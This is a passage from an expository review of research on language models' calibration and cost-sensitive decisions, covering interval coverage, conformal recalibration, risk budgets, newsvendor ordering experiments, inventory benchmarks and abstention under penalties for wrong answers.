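Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for ranges that would contain the answer 90 percent of the time. The 1,000 questions concerned quantities in the news, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, and the models could search older articles. The best model's ranges contained the answer 79.1 percent of the time and the worst model's 61.5 percent. If the misses split evenly above and below the ranges, the answer was above the top of the range in 10 to 19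 percent of cases, instead of 5. The ranges missed more often for very large quantities, and in tests at several confidence levels, the models fell further short of the requested level as it rose.

The errors are often like the shop's, with a good central estimate but too little spread. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models on data analysis, including estimating the size of causal effects. GPT-6 Astra's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 46 percent of the time. Across twelve models, 72 percent of the intervals that missed were centred about right but too narrow.

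Asking a model for a range at a higher confidence level may barely widen the range it gives. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, gave ranges that contained the answer 63 percent of the time at a stated confidence of 90 percent, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99. Ranges built from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer as it generated text did better, containing the answer 85, 89 and 90 percent of the time at the same three levels. The model's stated ranges therefore left out possibilities that its own output probabilities included.

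A model can forecast yes-or-no questions well and still estimate extreme outcomes badly. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models made better yes-or-no forecasts, with a correlation of 0.45 between capability and forecast quality. On matched questions about quantities, the correlation was −0.42 at a long horizon, mainly because of errors in the upper tail. Scoring numerical forecasts at a single threshold made more capable models look better again. A retailer who needs a 0.95 quantile should therefore check a model's quantiles directly.

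Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in four answers, only one of which could be right. The average total ranged from about 198 to 315 percent when the conversation presented the answers as the model's own. Comparing any of the individual confidence figures with a decision threshold would make little sense.

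Specialised forecasting software can also give wrong probabilities because it limits which quantiles it can produce. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model whose released version only produces quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9, and returns the nearest of these when a user asks for a more extreme one. A user who asks for the 0.99 quantile therefore gets the 0.9 quantile, and outcomes fell below that value 89.3 percent of the time. A shop that used it to set daily stock levels would run out on about 11 percent of days instead of 1 percent. Adding a formula to estimate the more extreme quantiles largely corrected the error.

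### Correcting the probabilities with past outcomes

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting new forecasts accordingly. Conformal prediction is a method of this kind that works with ranges or sets of possible outcomes. For the shop, it would go as follows:

1. Collect 99 past days that played no part in building the forecasting system.
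2. For each day, subtract the system's stated 0.95 quantile from actual demand. The result is negative if demand was lower.
3. Sort the 99 differences and take the 95th smallest.
4. Add that number to each new forecast.

If the number is 33, a forecast of 183 becomes an order of 216. This order will cover demand at least 95 percent of the time, however bad the original forecasts were, as long as the new days resemble the old ones. Epstein and colleagues used a two-sided version on their puzzles and brought coverage close to the stated levels.

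The method needs at least 19 past cases for a 0.95 quantile and 99 for a 0.99 quantile. Its guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Adding 33 units every day, like any fixed safety margin, may be too much in quiet weeks and too little in volatile ones.

The condition that new cases resemble old ones can fail even when the questions stay the same, if the model's settings change. These settings include how far the model's numbers are compressed and how random its output is. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined models calibrated under one group of settings and run under another. For two small models, coverage fell from about 90 percent to about 69 percent in the worst mismatch.

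### Choosing the threshold on reviewed cases

A user who only needs a yes-or-no decision can leave the probabilities uncorrected. They can use cases whose outcomes are known, such as those a doctor has already checked, to find the cut-off that would have produced the smallest total loss. The probabilities then only need to rank the cases correctly. In the next table, a miss counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1.

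| System's score | Cases | Events | Cost of acting on all of them | Cost of holding back on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 600 | 6 | 594 | **60** |
| 2–4% | 200 | 10 | 190 | **100** |
| 4–9% | 120 | 18 | **102** | 180 |
| Over 9% | 80 | 32 | **48** | 320 |

The formula gives a threshold of 9 percent, but the system's scores are too low. The event occurs in 15 percent of the cases scored between 4 and 9 percent. Lowering the threshold to 4 percent reduces the total cost from 388 to 310. If the costs change, the user has to choose a new threshold but can reuse the same reviewed cases.

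A good ranking can be more useful than good calibration. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied models that return a score instead of text. One task was to discard irrelevant documents. On one dataset, a small model called Kev had an average calibration error of 5 percentage points, but it scored a relevant document above an irrelevant one only 60 percent of the time. After further training, its calibration error rose to 16 points, but it ranked the relevant document higher 81 percent of the time. When at most 15 percent of the discarded documents could be relevant, only the retrained version had a cut-off that passed the researchers' statistical test.

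### Risk budgets

Such a limit, called a risk budget, caps the share of misses among the cases a system lets through. Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a cut-off to meet a risk budget, using 47 combinations of model and dataset and six budgets from 5 to 50 percent. The simplest sets the cut-off equal to the budget, which is safe if the scores are calibrated. Another uses reviewed cases to find the least restrictive cut-off that stays within the budget. The strictest also requires statistical evidence that the cut-off will stay within the budget on new cases.

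| How the cut-off was chosen | Results measured | Over budget | Average excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the budget | 250 | 42% | 7.1 |
| Best on reviewed cases | 209 | 52% | 1.2 |
| Passed a statistical test | 153 | 8% | 0.1 |

As expected, the cut-offs chosen on reviewed cases exceeded the limit about half the time. A cut-off that only just meets the limit in one sample is about as likely to exceed it in the next as to stay below it, though usually by a small amount. Trusting the scores led to much larger errors. With a limit of 15 percent, 61 percent of the messages that one model's cut-off let through were harmful.

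The statistical test calculates the chance of seeing so few misses if the true rate were over budget, and accepts a cut-off if that chance is at most 10 percent. Even with no misses, a 5 percent budget requires 45 reviewed cases below the cut-off, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. At that budget, only 10 of the 47 combinations produced an acceptable cut-off. In the others, the system would have to block every message or keep every document.

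A risk budget implicitly sets a cost ratio. If the riskiest case that the system lets through has probability *t*, the system is deciding as if the cost ratio were (1 − *t*)/*t*. This probability is usually well above the budget, because the budget limits an average.

If the budget allows up to 5 percent of held-back cases to be events, the system in the earlier table could hold back on all 920 cases scored below 9 percent, because only 34 of them (3.7 percent) are events. Assuming equal risk within each band, it could also hold back on 34 of the 80 cases in the top band, where the risk is 40 percent. Holding back on those top-band cases makes sense only if a miss is at most 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but for this user it is 10 times as bad.

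The implied ratio also depends on the mix of cases. If 500 of the 600 safest cases disappeared, the same budget would run out among cases with a 15 percent risk, and the implied ratio would be 5.7. Anyone setting a budget should calculate the implied ratio and check whether it is acceptable.

### Calibration for the decisions at stake

Full calibration requires every forecast to match the observed frequency. For a system that assigns probabilities to many possible diseases, the data needed to achieve this grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker requirement called decision calibration. It requires the loss a user calculates from the forecasts to match, on average, the loss they incur, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen class.

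For a single yes-or-no decision, the average forecast only needs to be right among the cases where the user acts and among the cases where they hold back. Suppose a clinic with a 9 percent threshold holds back on two equal groups of patients. The first has a forecast of 2 percent and a true risk of 6 percent, and the second has a forecast of 6 percent and a true risk of 2 percent. Both forecasts are wrong, but their average of 4 percent is correct, and holding back is right for both groups. This guarantee holds only for the costs it was designed for. A clinic with a cost ratio of 24, and so a threshold of 4 percent, would treat the wrong group.

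Zhao and colleagues tested their method on images of seven kinds of skin lesion, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's actual loss was generally much higher than the loss calculated from the forecasts. Afterwards the two nearly matched. In a wider test with randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of the loss to expect.

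Their method covers all loss functions with a limited number of actions, and the data it needs grow much more slowly than for full calibration. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

### Acting on a set of probabilities

When there are too few past outcomes to correct a forecast, a user can keep several plausible probabilities and choose the action with the best worst-case expected result. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply this idea to answering questions in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, where "credal" refers to a set of probability distributions. They train five small add-ons to the same language model in slightly different ways and take the lowest of the five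 probabilities for an answer.

The system answers if this lowest probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), the usual threshold for answering when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses κ points. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about a passage of text.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (κ) | Required lowest probability | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
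|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 54% | 93% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 28% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 100% |

The researchers' main rule has no explicit penalty for errors. It gives an answer only if the lowest probability for that answer is above the highest probability for every other, with an allowance for answers the system never wrote out. It made the same choice as the rule with κ = 1 on at least 98 percent of questions in every test, so it also implicitly penalizes errors.

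The lowest probability can be low for reasons mostly unrelated to doubt about the answer. On another set of questions, Llama's preferred answer was right 86 percent of the time, but the system answered only 1 percent of the questions at κ = 1. About 80 percent of the probability had gone to wordings that the system never wrote out. The method also can't detect a mistake that all five add-ons share.

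Conformal sets offer another way to define the worst case. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a user who wants the best result they can guarantee with, say, 95 percent probability. They prove that this user should take a suitably designed set that contains the truth 95 percent of the time and choose the action with the best worst-case result in that set. A user who wants the lowest expected loss should use calibrated probabilities instead.

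The two aims can conflict. If a patient has a 3 percent chance of having a disease, a 95 percent set may leave the disease out, and the patient would then go untreated under the rule. But if missing the disease is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, treating everyone with a risk above 1 percent minimizes expected harm.

### Whether caution counts twice

A designer who fears that a system will miss too many cases can give misses more weight or have the system use the highest plausible probability. Doing both may count the same worry twice. Suppose a miss is really 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but the designer enters 20 because the system has been wrong before. The threshold for acting falls from 9 percent to 4.8 percent. If the system also uses the highest of several probabilities, and that is typically twice the average, it will act whenever the average is above 2.4 percent.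 This is the same as treating a miss as about 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

Even when the penalty for errors is set correctly, a system that underestimates its chance of being right can lower its score by answering too rarely. In the question-answering test with a penalty of 4, the system earned 0.16 points per question, but it would have earned about 0.35 with the 33 percent cut-off meant for a penalty of 0.5. Its lowest probabilities understated its accuracy so much that answers above the 33 percent cut-off were right 93 percent of the time, while a penalty of 4 requires only 80 percent.

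The caution helped when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one. Under their main rule, the share of questions that Llama answered fell from 40 percent to 4 percent, and its preferred answer was right only 14 percent of the time. The implied cost of an error was the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the probabilities. Caution about beliefs can protect against wrong probabilities, which a cost ratio does not account for.

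How much extra caution is justified depends on what the user knows about the forecasts. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, look for the decision rule that performs best in the worst case, considering all the true frequencies that a given calibration guarantee allows. They prove that if the forecasts are decision-calibrated for the user's problem, the best rule is to act on them as they stand. The unequal error costs already provide all the caution needed, so adding a margin for doubtful probabilities would be double counting.

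With weaker guarantees, the worst-case rule can differ from the ordinary one, but it does not always lead to more precautions. If users know only that the forecasts are right on average, then under the worst-case rule they ignore individual forecasts and base every decision on the average risk. If the average risk is 5 percent and the threshold for taking precautions is 9 percent, they would take none, even for a patient with a forecast of 30 percent.

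The researchers also tested a worst-case rule on bicycle rentals and house prices, using a guarantee that follows from a common way of training forecasting models. The rule earned 2 and 4 percent less than acting directly on the forecasts in ordinary conditions, but 5 and 7 percent more under the conditions least favourable to acting directly.

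## Do language models adjust order quantities to lopsided costs?

A retailer that uses a language model to place orders needs those orders to change when its costs change. The newsvendor problem is a good test of this because the experimenter can state the demand distribution and the costs of ordering too much and too little. The decision-maker doesn't have to forecast demand, so a bad order must come from how it uses the information it was given.

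### How people order

Schweitzer and Cachon tested people on the two products described earlier. The best order is 225 units for the cheap product, which costs 3 francs a unit, and 75 for the expensive one, which costs 9. On average, participants ordered 177 of the cheap product and 134 of the expensive one. Both averages lie between the best order and the mean demand of about 150, a pattern researchers call the pull to the centre. Risk aversion can't explain it, because a risk-averse seller would order too little of both products.

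The pattern is well established. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, describe a project in which several research teams repeated ten influential experiments on business decisions, including this one, and got results in line with the originals. According to *OptiRepair* (2026), Bolton and Katok confirmed in 2008 that experience reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

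Ordering 177 instead of 225 loses the seller less than 5 percent of the possible profit on the cheap product, but ordering 134 instead of 75 loses 62 percent on the expensive one, because its margin is so thin.

### The same experiment with three older models

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all well behind today's models. In the prompt, they gave the model the price, the unit cost and the range of demand, asked it to maximize profit, and reminded it to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and after each round they told the model the actual demand and its profit. They ran each version ten times with different demand figures.

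The table compares the average orders with those of Schweitzer and Cachon's participants. The last column applies the profit formula for the expensive product to the average order. This slightly overstates profit, because orders that vary from round to round earn less than a steady order equal to their average.

| | Order, unit cost 3 | Order, unit cost 9 | Difference | Expected profit, unit cost 9 |
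|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 | 112.5 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 | −27 |

An order of 175 expensive units costs 1,575 francs. The seller can expect to sell about 124 of them for 1,487.5 francs, so the order loses 87.5 francs on average. Any order above 150 loses money on average, so all three models would have done better by ordering nothing. People also ordered too much, but not so much that they lost money.

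The models' replies often described the order as a "balance" between two risks, and some included the correct calculation but then adjusted the order away from it. The models also reacted to the latest demand figure, although demand in one round did not help predict demand in the next. After their largest errors, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved the next order towards the latest demand in 83 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units of the expensive product.

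### Ordering the mean or ignoring the costs

Orders from GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B hardly responded to the costs. The best orders for the two products differ by 150 units and people's orders differed by 43, while GPT-4's and GPT-4o's each differed by 7. LLaMA-8B ordered more of the product it should have ordered less of. Liu and colleagues regard anchoring on mean demand as a primary cause of these errors, but a seller who ordered the mean would order 150 of both products, and only LLaMA-8B came close to that. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered well above the mean in both cases.

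GPT-4 ordered as if a missed sale cost 1.6 times as much as a leftover unit when units cost 3 francs, and 1.4 times as much when they cost 9. The true ratios were 3 and one third, so a ninefold change in the true ratio had almost no effect on the ratio implied by its orders.

GPT-4's average order was between 163 and 183 in all six combinations of demand and cost, so it did well when the best order happened to fall in or near that range. When demand followed a bell curve, the best orders were 184 for the cheap product and 117 for the expensive one, and GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176. When demand was skewed, with occasional very high values, the best orders were 165 and 135, and GPT-4 ordered 168 and 164. Its orders for the cheap product were almost perfect in both tests. Liu and colleagues treat the skewed case as an exception to the usual under-ordering, but the narrow range of GPT-4's orders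 explains it.

GPT-4o's orders with skewed demand are a more convincing exception. It ordered 166 and 139 units, a difference of 27, while the best orders differ by 30. With bell-curve demand, its orders differed by only 12 units, while the best orders differ by 67.

### What supplying the formula changed

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models the formula for the critical fractile. Over the 15 rounds with the original range of demand, GPT-4o's error on the cheap product stayed almost constant, which they interpret as a sign that it adopted the best order immediately. GPT-4's error on the expensive product grew by about 1.2 units a round.

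In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 units but that it would order 210 to limit the risk of a surplus. Liu and colleagues attribute this reply to the expensive product, for which the formula gives 75 units. Either GPT-4 used the wrong cost or the reply is mislabeled.

A third experiment kept the formula but moved the demand range to 901–1,200 units, so that any order in it would make a profit. The best orders still differed by 150 units.

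| | Order, unit cost 3 | Order, unit cost 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 1,125 | 975 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 | 132 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 | 150 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,002 | 1,001 | 1 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o now adjusted their orders closely to the costs, but LLaMA-8B still did not. Liu and colleagues express the errors as percentages of the best order, which makes them look small. LLaMA-8B's error of 11 percent on the cheap product is 123 units, compared with 77 units in the first experiment. The model could not do the arithmetic. In one reply, it used a fractile of 0.25 instead of 0.75 and multiplied mean demand by it, which gives an order of 38 units.

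Since the formula and the range of demand both changed, the comparison can't show how much the formula contributed. Liu and colleagues conclude from the remaining errors that the biases come from the models' architecture and not from gaps in their knowledge. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that these models could apply the rule but usually did not unless the prompt supplied it.

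The researchers also describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 behaves less rationally than GPT-4o. Three models are too few to establish such a pattern. With evenly spread demand and no formula, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both adjusted their orders by 7 units in response to the costs.

### Why other experiments seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues gave the newsvendor problem to 11 models, none of which used extended reasoning before answering. Nine ordered significantly too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one, and the other two each made one of these errors. But a model that always ordered slightly more than the mean, whatever the costs, would also make both errors. Testing only whether orders are too high or too low therefore doesn't show whether a model responds to the costs at all.

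In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how far five models moved from mean demand towards the best order. Their anchoring factor is 0 if a model orders the best quantity and 1 if it orders the mean. For the cheap product in the earlier example, a factor of 0.4 would mean ordering 195 units when the best order is 225. The models played 20 rounds under each of two wordings, one about making profits and the other about avoiding losses.

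GPT-4o's anchoring factors were 1 and 0.925, so it ordered almost exactly the mean. GPT-4.1's factor was 0.405. DeepSeek-V3's was 1.375, which means it ordered less than the mean when it should have ordered more. AIM-Bench describes Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as completely immune to the bias. A prompt that encouraged slower, more reflective thinking reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's factor from about 0.7 to 0.25.

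These published factors cover only the high-margin case, so a model that always ordered 225 units would get a perfect score. Similarly, GPT-4 looked almost perfect with bell-curve demand when judged on the cheap product alone. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite may well have adjusted its orders to the costs, but showing this would require a test with a second set of costs.

AIM-Bench's longer simulations, in which stock carries over between periods, suggest that models differ in how much stock they hold by default. Given the same costs, Qwen held an average of 6.8 periods' worth of demand and ran out in 26 percent of periods. DeepSeek held 1.7 periods' worth and ran out in 54 percent. GPT-4.1 held 2.4 periods' worth, ran out about as often as Qwen, and incurred about half of Qwen's costs.

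Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) report the most favourable result in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. They simulated 40 participants with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 30 rounds, the models' orders clustered tightly around the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely. The price and unit cost changed between rounds, so staying near the best quantity required adjusting to those changes. The models also ordered more when told to seek risk and less when told to avoid it.

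GPT-4o thus ordered about the mean in AIM-Bench, somewhat more than the mean regardless of cost in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, and close to the best amount here. Randomness in the replies probably doesn't explain the difference, because Feng and colleagues used the same randomness setting as Liu and colleagues and got similar results at other settings.

The prompts are a more likely reason for the difference. Feng and colleagues gave the models complete instructions with worked examples of profit calculations, which may have led the models to do the calculation. They also present the results mainly as charts beside the erratic human orders, so "near the best order" is hard to compare with an average error in units. If wording alone can produce such different behaviour, a retailer needs to test the exact prompt it plans to use.

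### Ordering every week for a year

Most shops can carry leftover stock into the next week, have to wait for deliveries and must estimate demand themselves. Baek, Fu and colleagues built a test called InventoryBench around these conditions (*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 2026). It contains 1,320 ordering problems, each about 50 weeks long: 720 use artificial demand with features such as sudden jumps or trends, and 600 use sales of fashion products from H&M.

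The shop starts with no stock and five past demand figures. Missing a sale costs 1, 4 or 19 times as much as holding a leftover unit for a week, which corresponds to critical fractiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Deliveries arrive immediately, after four weeks, or after an unpredictable delay with some orders lost.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing order quantities. In the first, a standard ordering rule estimates demand from past figures, uses the critical fractile to set a target stock level, and orders up to that level, subject to a cap. In the second, a language model chooses the quantity alone. In the third, the model receives the rule's recommendation before choosing. In the fourth, the model estimates demand and delivery times, and the rule calculates the order from those estimates.

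In the one-period problem, a seller who follows a fractile of 0.95 has enough stock in 95 percent of periods. Baek and colleagues therefore measured the share of weeks in which each method had excess stock. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash. The last column gives the average profit as a share of what a seller with perfect foresight and unlimited supply would earn. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* ranks methods by the same measure.

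| Method | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 | 0.445 |
| Model estimates, rule orders | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 | 0.501 |
| Rule recommends, model orders | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 | **0.538** |
| Model alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 | 0.494 |

On its own, the model had excess stock in about three quarters of weeks, whether a missed sale cost the same as a leftover unit or 19 times as much. It responded to the costs less than a quarter as strongly as the rule did. The stock level depended less on the costs as the model gained more control over the final order.

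No method could match the fractiles exactly. With a four-week wait, the shop has nothing to sell in the first four weeks, so it can have excess stock in at most about 92 percent of all weeks. A lost order can empty the shelf later, and stock that arrives after demand has fallen may sit for weeks. Even the rule, which uses the correct fractile in every calculation, reached only 0.597 when the fractile was 0.95. Baek and colleagues therefore compare methods by the change across each row and do not treat the levels as a measure of accuracy.

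The model alone still earned more than the rule alone. Its advantage came from situations that the rule's assumptions don't cover, especially lost orders. When deliveries were unpredictable, the model scored 0.353 and the rule 0.154. Baek and colleagues found that the model could infer when an order would never arrive, whereas the rule kept counting it as stock on the way.

When demand was stable and deliveries predictable, the ranking reversed, with the rule scoring 0.802 and the model 0.653. When the rule calculated orders from the model's estimates, the score was 0.780, so the model's main weakness was in turning its estimates into orders. That step includes tracking deliveries as well as weighing the costs, and the scores don't show how much of the loss came from each.

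A classroom experiment with 69 participants tested whether people could improve on these decisions. Those who saw only the rule's recommendation scored 0.466, and those who also saw the model's recommendation and reasons scored 0.534. On the same three problems, the rule alone scored 0.376, and the model given the rule's recommendation scored 0.482. People helped most when they noticed something the model had missed, such as a lost order.

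### Newer models and better rules

*SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores of the ten published InventoryBench methods, nine of which consult a language model every week. A fixed target stock level, chosen in hindsight for each problem, scored 0.589 and beat all ten. No shop could choose its target in hindsight, but the comparison shows how much the published methods lose by holding the wrong amount of stock.

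SabreAgent scored 0.631, against 0.538 for the best earlier method. It uses a language model only before ordering begins, to suggest seasonal sales patterns from product descriptions and to propose types of ordering rule. Statistical forecasts and an optimisation program then place every order. Without the language model, the system scored about 0.618, so most of the gain came from better handling of costs and deliveries. Its designers had some information about the benchmark during development, which may have helped the score.

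Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, also beat the published methods without using a language model to place orders. A program calculated their ordering policy in advance from estimated probabilities and the stated costs. The published language-model methods use small, fast models, so these comparisons don't show how well a more capable model would order.

Vatsa and Eiers also ran a simulated coding task in which they knew the true probabilities. They asked a language model to estimate the probabilities and gave its estimates to a program that calculated the best decisions. The program's decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it made the decisions itself. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) found a similar advantage in leaving the calculation to a program after a language model had questioned the user.

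Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, separated beliefs from actions by having the models write down what they believed was happening. Each model managed an electronics importer for 26 weeks, during which hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier could arise. The test can show whether a model that has correctly identified a problem then places a sensible order, but not whether orders respond to a change in costs, because a missed sale always cost 20 dollars and holding a unit for a week always cost 1 dollar.

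A score of 0 means doing as well as a simple ordering rule that ignores warning signs. A score of 1 means doing as well as a program that calculates its beliefs and actions from the same weekly information but is also given the probability of each kind of disruption.

| Model | Problems identified | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
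| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually within a week, but two did worse than the rule that ignored every warning. Some responses were too weak. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion but counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock, stopped ordering by sea and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. Others were too expensive. After a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

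## Do language models decline to answer when mistakes are heavily penalised?

A model that answers questions must first decide whether to answer. The higher the penalty λ for a wrong answer, the more confident the model needs to be before answering: 9 percent for a penalty of 0.1 points, 91 percent for 10 and 99 percent for 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tests whether models apply these thresholds when the prompt states the penalty.

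### Ten models at penalties from 0.1 to 100

The test, called RiskEval, uses three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

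The prompt gave the scoring rule and asked the model for either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN". It did not give the threshold for abstaining, so the model had to work that out. The model stated its confidence in the same reply as its answer, not in a separate conversation, so the penalty could have influenced the stated confidence, but on average it hardly changed as the penalty rose.

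The share of questions answered hardly changed either, and the models still answered almost every question at penalties that called for widespread abstention. Telling them to abstain if they were not confident enough made almost no difference.

RiskEval measures the mismatch in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows the threshold rule, given its stated confidence. Normalised regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the model makes the wrong choice, and zero when it makes the right one. RiskEval also calculates what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The next table shows results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question, divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable.

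| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score with its own choices | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
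| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved every model's score, but the models that already followed it most often gained the least. Gemini 2.5 Flash's main fault was overconfidence, since its confidence in wrong answers was often high enough that the rule still called for answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided poorly when to answer, often doing so despite low confidence.

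Regret is a poor guide to how much a model loses, because it relies on the model's own confidence. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models on HLE, at 0.025, but one of the worse scores. Its stated confidence was usually near or above the threshold, so answering added little to its regret.

### How bad confidence estimates can improve the score

GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on HLE differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points, yet applying the rule to that confidence recovered most of the lost score. The rule depends only on whether the confidence is above or below the threshold. Suppose the penalty is 10 and a model's stated confidence in an answer is 70 percent, but the answer has only a 10 percent chance of being right. Because 70 percent is below the 91 percent threshold, the rule withholds the answer. This saves an expected 8.9 points, compared with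 the 2.3 points implied by the stated confidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that all the models it tested overestimated how likely they were to complete a task, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

Part of the gain comes simply from answering fewer questions. For a given penalty, the normalised score is

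share of questions answered × (accuracy of those answers − threshold).

When a model's accuracy is below the threshold, even withholding answers at random raises its average score. Withholding 84 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers at random would have raised its score on HLE from −0.537 to −0.087, the same increase the rule produced. A model that never answered would have scored zero, which is better than any model scored on HLE at these penalties, with or without the rule.

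Random withholding can bring a negative score up to zero but not above it. On GPQA Diamond, again at penalties of 10 and above, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to 0.007, so the answers it kept must have been better than average. The benefit over never answering was still tiny. On GSM8K, where GPT-5-nano was right more than 95 percent of the time but its stated confidence averaged only 81 percent, the rule slightly lowered its score.

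Comparing methods that answer the same share of questions is a fairer test of whether confidence helps. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this for models trained to abstain, and separates the errors they avoid by giving better answers from those they avoid by better choosing which answers to withhold. A score that combines both improvements with the effect of answering fewer questions cannot show whether a model has become better at recognising its own mistakes.

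### Whether stated confidence drives the choice

The RiskEval paper acknowledges that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief behind its choice. The model would then score worse on policy consistency and regret for departing from a stated confidence that wasn't the basis for its choice.

Even if this objection is right, it doesn't explain why raising the penalty barely changed how often the models answered. If a model's hidden belief stays the same while the penalty rises from 0.1 to 100, the model should answer fewer questions unless it is almost certain of all its answers. Most of these models' answers on HLE were wrong, so such certainty would be a serious error. The objection makes it harder to tell whether the belief or the choice is at fault, but at least one of them must be.

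Other experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence is related, though imperfectly, to whether it answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well confidence predicts whether a model will abstain and whether its answer is right. On a set of factual questions, Gemma 3 27B's numerical confidence was about 75 percent accurate at ranking a question it would answer above one it would decline. It was only 55 percent accurate at ranking a right answer above a wrong one, barely better than chance. A recalibrated measure based on the model's output probabilities predicted correctness better, at 62 percent, and abstention slightly worse, at 71 percent.

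*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option, to abstain. It estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. The prompt for this part urged caution but stated no penalty, so a model could use its confidence to decide whether to answer here and still keep the same threshold in RiskEval whatever the penalty.

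Models told to answer only above a given confidence level abstained more as that level rose but did not follow it closely, according to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. GPT-4o declined to answer 47 percent of questions when the threshold was only 10 percent.

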